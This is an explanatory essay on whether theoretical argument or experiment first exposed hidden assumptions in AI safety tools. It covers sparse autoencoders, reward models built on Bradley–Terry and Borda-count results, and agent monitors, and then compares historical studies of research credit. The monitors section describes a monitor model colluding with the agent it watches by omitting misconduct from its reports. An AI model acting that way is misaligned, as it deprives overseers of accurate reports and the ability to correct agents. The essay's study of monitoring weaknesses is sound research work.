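# Whether theory or experiment first exposed flawed assumptions in AI safety tools

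## The tools, their assumptions and the question

A safety tool is any technical method that AI developers or outside researchers apply to real AI models to steer what the models do, inspect the computation inside them, or check their conduct while they work. Every tool works only under certain conditions, which its builders have not always stated or tested. It is an open question whether mathematical and conceptual argument or experiment tends to be first to reveal that a condition is false, and the answer affects how funders divide money between the two.

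Researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks, to break a language model's internal activity into readable parts called latents. Each latent switches on for some inputs and stays at zero for the rest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent for Google's model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S but stayed at zero on "short", a word the model could spell. Such a gap is harmless in spelling, but Chanin and colleagues point out that people may want latents to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where it would matter a good deal.

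Reading that latent as an S-detector relied on a tacit assumption, meaning a condition that a tool needs in order to work as described but that its builders did not state or test. Here, the assumption was that the autoencoder would give the property its own latent, which would fire whenever the property was present. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses a related term, failure mode, for a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The two terms overlap, since a tool enters a failure mode when one of its assumptions is false. But engineers may already know about a failure mode and plan around it, which they can't do with a tacit assumption until someone points it out.

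### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Dung and Mai describe as a default ingredient in many training pipelines, trains a language model to give answers that people like. Developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer during training, so they use a second model, the reward model, to score answers instead. To build it, they have the language model write two responses to the same prompt and record which one a human rater prefers. After many such comparisons, they train the reward model to give preferred responses higher scores, which it tends to do. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

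The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, set it out as follows. If $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are the scores of responses $a$ and $b$, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response about 73 per cent, and a gap of three points gives it about 95 per cent. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice, so it is large for a confident wrong prediction and close to zero for a confident right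 one.

The formula explicitly allows for error, because people are inconsistent, but not for steady disagreement between raters. In effect, it treats all the raters as one person who has one set of scores and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 always prefer response $a$ and the other 40 always prefer $b$. The reward model receives the same data as it would from a single rater who picks $a$ six times in ten, so it learns the same score gap, about 0.4.

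Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater is. The tool therefore depends on raters differing only by noise. Among its other requirements, Dung and Mai mention that raters must recognise good performance when they see it. That requirement concerns the quality of the judgments, while the one about noise concerns what happens when developers pool them, even if each one is sound.

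### Sparse autoencoders

A reward model scores outputs but doesn't show the computation that produced them. Inside a language model, each fragment of text becomes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which changes from layer to layer. Reading this vector one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

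Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation that most later work has taken up. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of legal language. On their account a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that direction need not line up with any neuron. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum

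$$x_1W_1+x_2W_2+x_3W_3+\dots$$

This is the linear representation hypothesis. It requires only the step from features to activations to be linear, so the features may be complicated functions of the text. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, if few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

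If they are right, reading a model means undoing a mixture: given the sum, find the directions and the strengths. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. In the notation of Shu and colleagues, the encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{z}$ and computes

$$h(\mathbf{z})=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z}\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}+b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ a list of learned offsets, and ReLU an operation that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $h(\mathbf{z})$ is the activity of one latent, and there are many more latents than entries in $\mathbf{z}$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

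$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}=h(\mathbf{z})\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, so apart from the offset the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of directions, just as the hypothesis has it. Training minimises the loss

$$\text{loss}=\sum_i (z_i-\hat{z}_i)^2+\alpha\sum_j h_j$$

Here $z_i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ are matching entries of the original vector and the rebuilt copy, and $h_j$ is the activity of latent $j$, which is never negative. The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second adds up the activity of all the latents, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that activity is penalized. If $\alpha$ is zero, the autoencoder can copy its input well without sorting anything into separate parts, and if $\alpha$ is too large, it loses information. At some value in between, it has to represent each vector with a small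 number of active latents, and the hope is that these will be the features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave a reason for that hope. They assumed that every activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown true features, and cited earlier experiments and proofs in which a penalty of this form recovered the features behind such data. To label each latent, they showed a language model texts on which it fired, had the model describe the latent, and measured how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other texts. One latent received the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". Researchers have since varied the design, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

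So the tool works only if each feature is a single direction and the sparsity penalty separates those directions, one per latent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that many researchers call the autoencoder's units "latents" because "feature" already has several meanings. Having two words makes it possible to ask whether the latents match the features.

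These assumptions were not entirely tacit. Elhage and colleagues said that the claim about directions was not trivial, and argued for it. Cunningham and colleagues introduced their premise with the word "suppose". Many later users of the tools seem to have forgotten this caution and cited the premise without examining it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that a substantial fraction of the work it reviewed uses the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools.

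The premise also has more than one version. Lee and colleagues adopt a distinction between a strong hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak one, that some are. The weak one is very hard to refute, but it is of limited use to anyone who hopes that an autoencoder will list everything a model represents, because that would require something close to the strong version. "Linear" also has two meanings, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). It can mean that each feature lies along one direction, or that representations add up and scale in proportion. Evidence against the first meaning may not count against the second, so a report that "the" hypothesis has failed needs some care.

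### Monitors

Language models now work as agents that run commands and edit files for long stretches without a person watching. A monitor is an AI model that reviews what such an agent does and reports misconduct. Typically, software logs the agent's instructions, its commands and their results, and often its written reasoning. The monitor receives this log and a description of what counts as misconduct, then returns a verdict or a severity score. When a case exceeds some threshold, the system sends it to a person or stops the agent. Lowering the threshold catches more misconduct but also gives reviewers more false alarms.

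OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system: probes that read the agent's internal activity, a model that reviews its conduct, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The company uses this system to assess its models as well as to catch incidents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to find out how well the models behave, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

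A monitor may miss misconduct because it lacks the skill to recognise it. Developers can estimate that risk by planting known misconduct in the logs and measuring how much the monitor catches. A monitor may also collude with the model it watches, meaning that the two coordinate on an outcome that they prefer and that defeats the purpose of having one check the other. A colluding monitor would recognise the misconduct but leave it out of its report, and it might do so only when it judged the case to be real. Anyone who relies on a monitor therefore assumes that a model able to detect misconduct will also report it. A good score on planted cases is much stronger evidence that the monitor can detect misconduct than that it will report it.

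### Anticipation, surprise and the cases between them

A flaw counts as a theoretical anticipation if someone derived it from the tool's definition, or from older theory, before anyone measured it in the tool. It counts as an empirical surprise if someone first noticed it in data, or in an experiment designed to test something else.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive a flaw from a definition. In the encoder above, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold, which means it fires on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore match a feature exactly only if a flat boundary separates the cases that have the feature from those that lack it. Deriving this takes the formula and some geometry, but no trained model. Whether the derivation also counts as an anticipation depends on what others had already measured by 2025.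 A surprise, by contrast, might occur when an engineer opens a latent's record for an unrelated purpose and finds a zero where there should be a signal.

Many discoveries cannot be credited clearly to either theory or experiment. A toy model, for example, is an experiment that researchers design around a theoretical argument. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. They varied how often the features appeared because they suspected that rarity allowed features to share dimensions. When features were often present, a network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The finding depended on an experiment designed to test their suspicion. It does not settle what large models do, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear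 what to generalize to real networks".

Stress tests, which are experiments built to make a safety tool fail under controlled conditions, raise the same difficulty, since whoever builds one already suspects a weakness, whether from a worked-out theory or a hunch. A proof written after someone sees an anomaly explains the flaw but did not predict it. A relevant theorem may also exist in a neighbouring field before anyone applies it to the tool. Hindupur and colleagues note that their argument resembles a 2019 result about disentanglement, the attempt to make a network separate the factors behind its data. According to that result, which appeared four years before Cunningham and colleagues published their autoencoders, a model's built-in biases must match the structure of the data. How much credit theory gets for such an unapplied warning depends on the rules for assigning credit.

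Whether theory or experiment exposed past flaws first has practical consequences, because people treat the answer as evidence about where the next flaw will turn up, and hence about what to fund. Sharkey and colleagues review the known problems with sparse autoencoders and conclude that the field needs firmer theoretical foundations, though they grant that confused concepts can still be useful in practice. Someone else could see the same problems as a case for more testing.

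The money at stake is modest compared with the harm a missed flaw could do. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together one time in ten, and the nine extra techniques add nothing. An unstated assumption shared by several tools would push the risk towards one in ten, and developers could not allow for that assumption until someone identified it.

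If theoretical arguments usually expose flaws first, funding theory produces warnings before a tool is in wide use, though it takes some researchers' time. If experimental surprises usually come first, warnings will come mainly from people who run tools on real models and examine the errors closely, and a funder should pay for that work instead. Knowing which came first is not enough to support either conclusion, since even an early derivation protects nobody if no tool builder reads it. A list of confirmed flaws also makes both theory and experiment look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out predicted flaws that never appeared and stress tests that found nothing.

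## How to date a discovery and assign credit

Deciding whether theory or experiment first exposed a flaw requires a date for the exposure, and there are at least four candidates: when someone first states the flaw, when someone first derives it or shows it in a toy model, when someone first measures it in the tool on real models, and when someone first acts on it by changing the tool, restricting its use or giving it up. One team may do all four within a week, or different people may do them over several years.

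### An invented example

Suppose a company builds a lie detector for a language model. Its engineers train a small classifier on the model's internal activity while the model writes true and false sentences in English, then use the classifier to flag lies in every language. They tacitly assume that the model represents lying the same way in all of them.

In March 2021 a blogger remarks that a lie detector fitted to one language might miss lies in others. In June 2022 a mathematician trains a tiny network on two artificial languages and shows that a detector fitted to one can fail on the other. In February 2023 an engineer investigating a translation fault, who has read neither the blogger nor the mathematician, notices that the company's detector catches 90 per cent of lies in English but 40 per cent in Swahili. In November 2023 a second company reads the engineer's report and retrains its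 own detector on twelve languages.

Each of the four can claim to have been first, depending on how the discovery is dated. The first statement of the problem was an argument, made almost two years before the first measurement, which was accidental. Someone who cares only about when the tool became safer would choose November 2023, 32 months after the blog post.

The dates need not fall in this order. A cautious developer might train on twelve languages before anyone has measured a problem. An engineer might find the gap by accident before anyone has thought about it, in which case the first statement of the flaw is a report of a measurement. The record should therefore show both the date and whether the person who first stated the flaw argued from the tool's definition or found it in data.

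### Transmission, specificity and the counterfactual

Work can come first without helping anyone, as with the blogger in the example, who was right but had no effect. Three further tests assess whether early work was useful.

Transmission concerns whether the later party knew the earlier work. The evidence is citations, acknowledgements and shared authors. A shared author is nearly conclusive. A citation is weaker, because researchers often find earlier work only when they write up their own or when a reviewer points it out. Hindupur and colleagues mention the 2019 result on disentanglement, so they knew of it by the time they published, but it may not have given them their idea. A missing citation is even weaker evidence that the later work was independent, because people in a small field talk to each other and forget where they heard things. "No documented link" is therefore a safer entry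 than "independent".

An earlier statement is specific if it named this tool and this failure, not only a general danger. "Lie detectors trained in English may miss lies in Swahili" is specific. "Classifiers often fail on unfamiliar data" covers the same case, but it also covers many others and would still be true if the detector had worked perfectly in Swahili. One test is whether a reader at the time could have designed the decisive experiment from the statement alone.

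The counterfactual test is whether the flaw would have come to light soon anyway. Independent rediscovery gives a rough estimate. If a second team that knows nothing of the first reports the same flaw four months later, the first team gave the field about four months of extra warning. Another guide is whether routine practice would have exposed the flaw. Anyone who tried the detector in a second language would have seen the gap, so the blogger's prediction might have saved little time even if the company had read it. But an early argument could save years if ordinary tests can't reveal the flaw.

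### Traps in the record

People who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Writing on AI safety is full of broad warnings, for instance that a system will exploit any error in the measure it optimises. A reader who already knows how a tool failed can easily find that failure in such a warning. It helps to record the warning's wording and date before reading the later work, and to check what else the same writer predicted. A writer who issued fifty warnings, one of which came true, has a weaker claim to credit than a writer who issued two, one of which came true.

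Revisions can make a claim look older than it is. A preprint keeps its original submission date when its authors replace the text and sometimes the title, so a claim added in the third version can be dated a year too early. The only remedy is to compare versions. Official reports also change between drafts. In 1966 US officials circulated a draft about Project Hindsight, a Defense Department study of where weapons technology came from. The draft concluded that recent undirected science had contributed very little to the weapons studied. After the National Science Foundation and a White House science office expressed concern, the final version stated that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need. Catalogue dates can also be wrong. A university repository gives 2010 as the date of a medical report that appeared in August 2003, and a seven-year error would reverse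 the order of most events in AI safety.

Researchers also announce findings on blogs and forums, and later papers may not cite these posts. For example, an informal post described how sparse autoencoder latents miss cases before the paper did. Someone who searches only the formal literature will date the discovery of such a flaw too late, and may credit theory instead of experiment if the post reported an experiment and the paper made an argument.

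Some relevant work was never published. A team that looks for a predicted flaw and finds nothing has little to gain from writing it up, so failed predictions are rarely reported. A company that finds a flaw in its own tool may fix it quietly. "First measured" therefore refers to the earliest measurement that someone reported publicly, which probably makes experimenters inside companies look slower than they were.

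### Project Hindsight

Several groups have tried to assign credit for whole fields, but they compared basic research with applied work rather than theory with experiment. The two divisions differ, since a laboratory measurement made out of curiosity is basic and a calculation for a missile designer is applied. The groups' percentages therefore can't be carried over to AI safety. Their methods are still instructive, because the groups faced the same problems of dating and credit and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

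*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report on the Defense Department's study, covers 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. Teams of military and civilian specialists compared most of them with older equipment that did roughly the same job, and listed the new ideas. They asked the people who had used an idea where they got it, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached the originator. They documented 710 "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work of examining or testing it.

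The teams classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. In 98 per cent of the science events, the scientist had a practical problem in mind. Science not directed towards a particular need supplied only 0.3 per cent of all events.

This result depended heavily on how far back the teams looked. They traced technology to about 1945 and accepted some science from as early as 1935. If the older weapon already contained a cruder form of some technology, they went back only to when that weapon was developed. Engineers began developing the Bullpup missile in 1954, so the search for its new technology reached back at most about nine years before that work began. Yet the project estimated that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, and that some undirected research took 20 or more. Fewer than 16 per cent of the technology events rested on science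 from after 1935. The others drew on trial and error, on inventions that needed no scientific explanation, or on nineteenth-century theory, which a physicist might reasonably still count as a contribution from theory.

Comparing new weapons with older ones had a similar effect, because the count excluded whatever the two shared. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 summary in *Science*, that only 10 per cent of the innovations behind an improvement existed when engineers designed the earlier system. That figure is partly due to the method, because the teams were looking for things the earlier system lacked.

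Each event also counted equally, so the transistor had the same weight as a technique for welding aluminium. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering argued that all the advances within one weapon depend on each other, since a transistor does little for a missile's guidance computer if every other part is still large and heavy. It conceded that this argument fails for an idea used in many weapons. It also estimated that a more exhaustive search might have found two to three times as many events as the 710 identified, and warned against using those events to judge the value of the whole stock of knowledge.

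Finally, the sponsor had a stake in the answer. By the project's estimate, the Defense Department had paid for about 60 per cent of relevant American research and development, but the investigators traced 95 per cent of the useful knowledge to work the department had supported directly or indirectly. The department's needs may have been unusual enough to explain the gap, but the investigators were mostly defence staff, and they started their tracing from defence projects.

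### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a reply called TRACES from a research group at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Its teams studied five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, the magnetic ferrites in early computer memories, and matrix isolation, which traps reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them. They followed events as far back as the 1850s. They traced ferrites, for example, from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

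The teams sorted events into non-mission research, done to gain knowledge without special regard to its use; mission-oriented research, done for a specific application; and development. About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

A rough check using the TRACES figures suggests that its longer look-back explains only part of its disagreement with Project Hindsight. Twenty years before the innovation, 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, against 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. From 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, a team that ignored everything older than 20 years would therefore keep 21 non-mission events. If the other 30 events followed the mission-oriented pattern, the team would keep about 19 of those. The non-mission share would then fall from 70 per cent to 53 per cent,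 which is still far above Project Hindsight's figures of 9 per cent and 0.3 per cent.

The categories and the choice of cases must explain much of the rest. Suppose a physicist with no particular device in mind studied magnetic materials within a military programme meant to improve electronics. Project Hindsight would probably have classed the work as directed because it belonged to an agency's programme, while a TRACES team could have classed it as non-mission because it served no specific application. Project Hindsight also classed every new material as technology, whatever its makers had intended.

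The studies also stopped at different points. Project Hindsight counted ideas that arose after engineers had begun to develop a weapon. These made up about 41 per cent of the events for the Lance missile and 60 per cent for Minuteman II. TRACES stopped at each innovation, so it left out later improvements, which are mostly applied work. And a new civilian invention may simply owe more to undirected science than an upgraded missile does.

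Critics of TRACES add that each team classified its own events without detailed shared rules, which could have led to overcounting non-mission events. The sponsor of TRACES had as clear an interest in its result as the Defense Department had in the result of its own study.

### Comroe and Dripps

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical researchers, thought both sides had argued from examples they had picked themselves. Their 1974 article, *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, described a study that would avoid this. They admitted to a "strong personal conviction" in favour of basic research, so they asked physicians and surgeons to choose the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945. Open heart surgery came first on almost every list.

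For each of the top ten advances, they asked what people had to learn before the next step could follow. Open heart surgery needs a pump that adds oxygen to the blood while the heart is still, the pump needs drugs that stop blood from clotting, and research in basic physiology led to the discovery of one such drug, heparin. Safe transfusion depends on Karl Landsteiner's work on blood groups, which he studied as a problem in immunology. They set no limit on how far back they would look, and traced one advance to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752. At that stage they had about 150 bodies of knowledge and 3,000 scientific reports, and planned to analyse the 500 most important reports in detail.

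The results appeared in *Science* in 1976. According to Dario Ringach, who defended the study in Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), Comroe and Dripps examined 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 of them essential. They found that 41 per cent of the essential articles had no clinical aim when written, and that 62 per cent of the key articles came from basic research. The figures differ partly because an article counted as clinically oriented if it only mentioned an interest in a disease, even when the work itself explored a basic question in animals.

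In 1987 Richard Smith called Comroe and Dripps's study "unscientific". They had consulted 40 physicians without explaining how they chose them or how many had declined, then sent a list to "40 to 50 specialists in each field" without explaining how they combined the votes. Ringach accepts that details are missing but thinks someone could fill them in and repeat the study.

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat it for neonatal intensive care and concluded that the method, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then devised another method, which started from recent papers on each of five advances. They kept the most-cited 5 per cent, collected everything those papers cited, kept the top 5 per cent again, and repeated this for earlier generations of papers. They classified each paper by the journal that published it. After a lag of about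 17 years, between 2 and 21 per cent of the research counted as basic.

Much of the fall from 62 per cent to at most 21, which looks like a refutation, may come from how the journals were classified. In some generations, about 40 per cent of the papers came from journals that the scheme could not place, so the basic share could not have exceeded about 60 per cent even if every other paper had been basic. A reader commenting under Ringach's article added that the example of a "clinical investigation" journal was *Immunology*, which mostly prints basic research. Jonathan Grant later told Ringach that he had come to see the classification as too crude, and Grant and colleagues had warned against reading too much into the result. Speaking of Research is hardly neutral, since it campaigns for animal research, but these objections are valid regardless.

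The studies behind these percentages asked different questions. Project Hindsight asked what was new since the last version, which favours recent, applied work. Comroe and Dripps asked what had to be known, which nearly always leads back to basic science, since surgery needs microbiology and microbiology needs the microscope. Applying the same two questions to AI safety tools would not establish who warned of a flaw. Asking what changed in the month before the flaw came to light would favour experiment, while asking what its discoverers had to know would favour theory, because even linear algebra would count.

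### Starting from successes

All these studies also began with something that worked. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that studying only research that people had used might miss important things. When Chait, Lyons and colleagues revived the method between 2004 and 2006, they too chose weapons that had reached production, such as the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter.

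A study can instead start with early research and follow it forwards. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) began with 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 whose authors claimed that their work might lead to a treatment or a preventive measure, and checked which ones led to clinical trials and use. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties*, by Abdalla, Abdalla and Abdalla, found that 37,050 articles, about 1.5 per cent of the 2.4 million published over the same decade, reached a reference work for doctors. An equivalent study for AI safety would start with a list of predicted flaws, drawn up before anyone knew which were real, and check how often the predictions came true.

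### The scoring sheet

These disputes suggest some rules for scoring a flaw in a safety tool. The search for earlier statements has no cut-off date, because a cut-off would penalise old theory, but a warning about a general danger does not count as a prediction of the flaw. Older theory that nobody had applied to the tool is noted separately and does not change the verdict. Toy models count as mixed, as do stress tests that grew out of a suspicion, so that relabelling them cannot shift the credit to theory or experiment. The verdicts are not added up, because some flaws matter more than others. The one-year threshold in the counterfactual entry is arbitrary, but a fixed threshold is better than one that changes from case to case.

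| Entry | What to record | The invented lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| First stated | Date, person, original wording, and whether it came from argument or data | March 2021, blogger, by argument |
| First derived or shown in a toy model | Date, and the assumptions behind the result | June 2022, mathematician, toy model with two artificial languages |
| First measured in the tool on real models | Date, size of the effect, and what the experiment was for | February 2023, engineer, 90 against 40 per cent, while looking into another fault |
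| First acted on | Date, and what changed in the tool or its use | November 2023, second company, retraining on twelve languages |
| Transmission | Shared author or explicit credit; citation only; no documented link | No link from the blogger or mathematician to the engineer; explicit credit from the second company to the engineer |
| Specificity | This tool and this failure; a class of methods that includes the tool; a general danger only | This tool and this failure |
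| Counterfactual | Likely within a year anyway; unlikely within a year; unclear | Likely, since any test in a second language would show the gap |
| Gaps in the record | Older theory that nobody had applied, uncited posts, changed versions, signs of unpublished tests | The engineer's report does not mention the blog post |
| Verdict | Theoretical anticipation, empirical surprise or mixed | Mixed: a toy model came first, but the company learned of the flaw by accident |

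## Reward models and raters who disagree

People want different things from a language model, and developers sometimes ask different raters to judge by different standards. Either way, the raters disagree systematically, so the assumption that they differ only by noise is false. In December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how this disagreement affects a reward model's scores. Their main result is a theorem, and much of the mathematics behind it was decades old. But developers already had data showing that raters disagreed, so it isn't obvious whether theory or data came first.

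### A model of hidden context

An ordinary reward model assumes that a response $a$ has a single value, $u(a)$. The hidden-context model gives it a value $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, such as the rater's identity. Each comparison comes with a random $z$. The rater picks whichever response is worth more given that $z$, or tosses a coin if they are worth the same. However much data the developer collects, all it reveals about a pair is how often each response wins:

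$$p(a,b)=\Pr_z[u(a,z)>u(b,z)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z[u(a,z)=u(b,z)]$$

The hidden variable $z$ might also be the day of the week, if raters' moods vary with it. If a developer asks some raters for the more helpful response and others for the less harmful one, then merges their answers, $z$ is the instruction each rater received. $z$ can also represent simple error. If it adds a normally distributed random amount to the value of each response, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older model related to Bradley–Terry.

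A reward model works as its builders hoped when raters disagree only through plain error of this sort. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank responses by their average value if the deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. The guarantee no longer holds when some responses divide people more than others do, as one would expect of answers about politics, religion or money.

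### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. It ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others on average. With $n$ options,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

where the sum includes $a$ against itself, which counts as one half. The theorem states that Bradley–Terry training gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited data, scores that can take any value, and raters who compare every pair of options equally often.

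The reason is fairly simple. Training stops at scores where no small change would reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For option $a$, that condition works out as

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(c)}}=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The right-hand side is the number of contests $a$ would win, on average, if it met every other option once, and the left-hand side is the number the fitted scores predict. Training therefore makes each option's predicted total match its real total. It generally can't also match the win rate for every pair, because $n$ options have only $n-1$ independent score gaps but $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

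Now add one half to both sides, for $a$ against itself. The left-hand side becomes a function of $u(a)$ that is the same for every option:

$$s(x)=\sum_c\frac{e^{x}}{e^{x}+e^{u(c)}}$$

This function always rises with $x$, so the option with the higher score has the higher total, and the total is $n$ times the Borda count. Developers often penalize large scores, which adds another rising term and leaves the order unchanged.

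The argument requires that raters see every pair equally often. Otherwise, each term in the two sums has its own weight, and there is no longer one function $s$ for all options. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Real datasets often contain only one pair of responses per prompt, and a neural network applies what it learns from one prompt to others. The Borda theorem is therefore more useful for indicating the kind of error to expect than for predicting a particular reward model's scores.

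### Student aid

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, to put invented numbers on the example, that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 per cent gain 20. The average gain is

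$$0.2\times 20-0.8\times 1=3.2$$

so the chatbot should mention it. But the grant loses 80 per cent of the comparisons. Its Borda count is 0.35, against 0.65 for leaving it out, and its score comes out about 1.4 points lower. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to leave it out.

If the poorer students gained 2,000 instead of 20, the data and the scores would be the same, because a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count is equivalent to replacing the value each rater gives a response with that response's percentile among all the responses for that rater, then averaging the percentiles across raters. A response's percentile can't exceed 100, however much someone needs it. That hurts the poorer students here, although Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that catering to whoever has the most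 extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

A developer could instead ask users for numerical ratings and fit the scores by least squares. These scores would converge on the average, 3.2. But people find it much harder to give consistent numbers than to choose between two responses, which is why developers collect comparisons.

### Five raters and three responses

It would be natural to conclude from the student-aid case that reward models side with the majority. They don't always do that either. Suppose three raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so it wins every majority contest it enters. The Borda counts are

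$$\mathrm{BC}(A)=\frac{0.5+0.6+0.6}{3}=0.567\qquad \mathrm{BC}(B)=\frac{0.5+0.4+1.0}{3}=0.633$$

so B comes first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives B a score of 0.31, A a score of 0 and C a score of −1.24, with the following predictions:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first response | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
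| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are all wrong individually, but they add up to the right totals. A should win 1.2 contests out of two, and its predicted chances of winning, 0.42 and 0.78, add up to 1.2. B beats C by such a wide margin that B's score rises above A's.

Whether B is the wrong winner is debatable. No rater puts B last, while two of the five put A last, so B may be the better compromise. Maskin defends the Borda count on related grounds in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Kenneth Arrow's condition requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two, and Maskin thinks this is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from considering how strongly people feel. But Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a similar case in which B still gets the higher score even though A is also far better on average. Sixty per cent of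 raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, for an average of 6, while B averages only 2.8.

Either way, B's win depends on C, which all five raters place directly below B. If the developer removes C, A wins. In *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, Dummett (1998) discusses this pattern as a standard objection to the Borda count, because someone can help a favourite by adding an option that everyone ranks just below it. Dummett thought there was little to fear from deliberate use of the trick. With a reward model, it might happen by accident, since a language model writes the candidate responses and some will be slightly worse copies of others.

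The sampling schedule can also change the winner. If the developer has raters compare B with C less than a third as often as the other two pairs, A wins, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Lying can also change the winner. The three raters who favour A could pretend to prefer C whenever they compare B with C. If two of them do this, B's Borda count drops to 0.5 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Dummett for this incentive to misreport, but his article is mainly about added options. *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* is more relevant, and supports "the general view" that the rule is highly vulnerable to strategic voting. A paid rater who sees a few hundred unrelated pairs has little reason to lie and no easy way to learn what the others think. The risk is probably greater where a company trains on feedback from its customers, some of whom care about the result and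 can coordinate.

### What no algorithm can recover from comparisons

Developers could replace the Borda count with another rule, for example by training a model to estimate $p(a,b)$ for each pair and then applying Copeland's rule. Copeland's rule ranks options by majority contests won minus contests lost, and it would put A first among the five raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that several voting rules need only these pairwise shares, so developers get the Borda count because of the loss function they chose, not because the data requires it.

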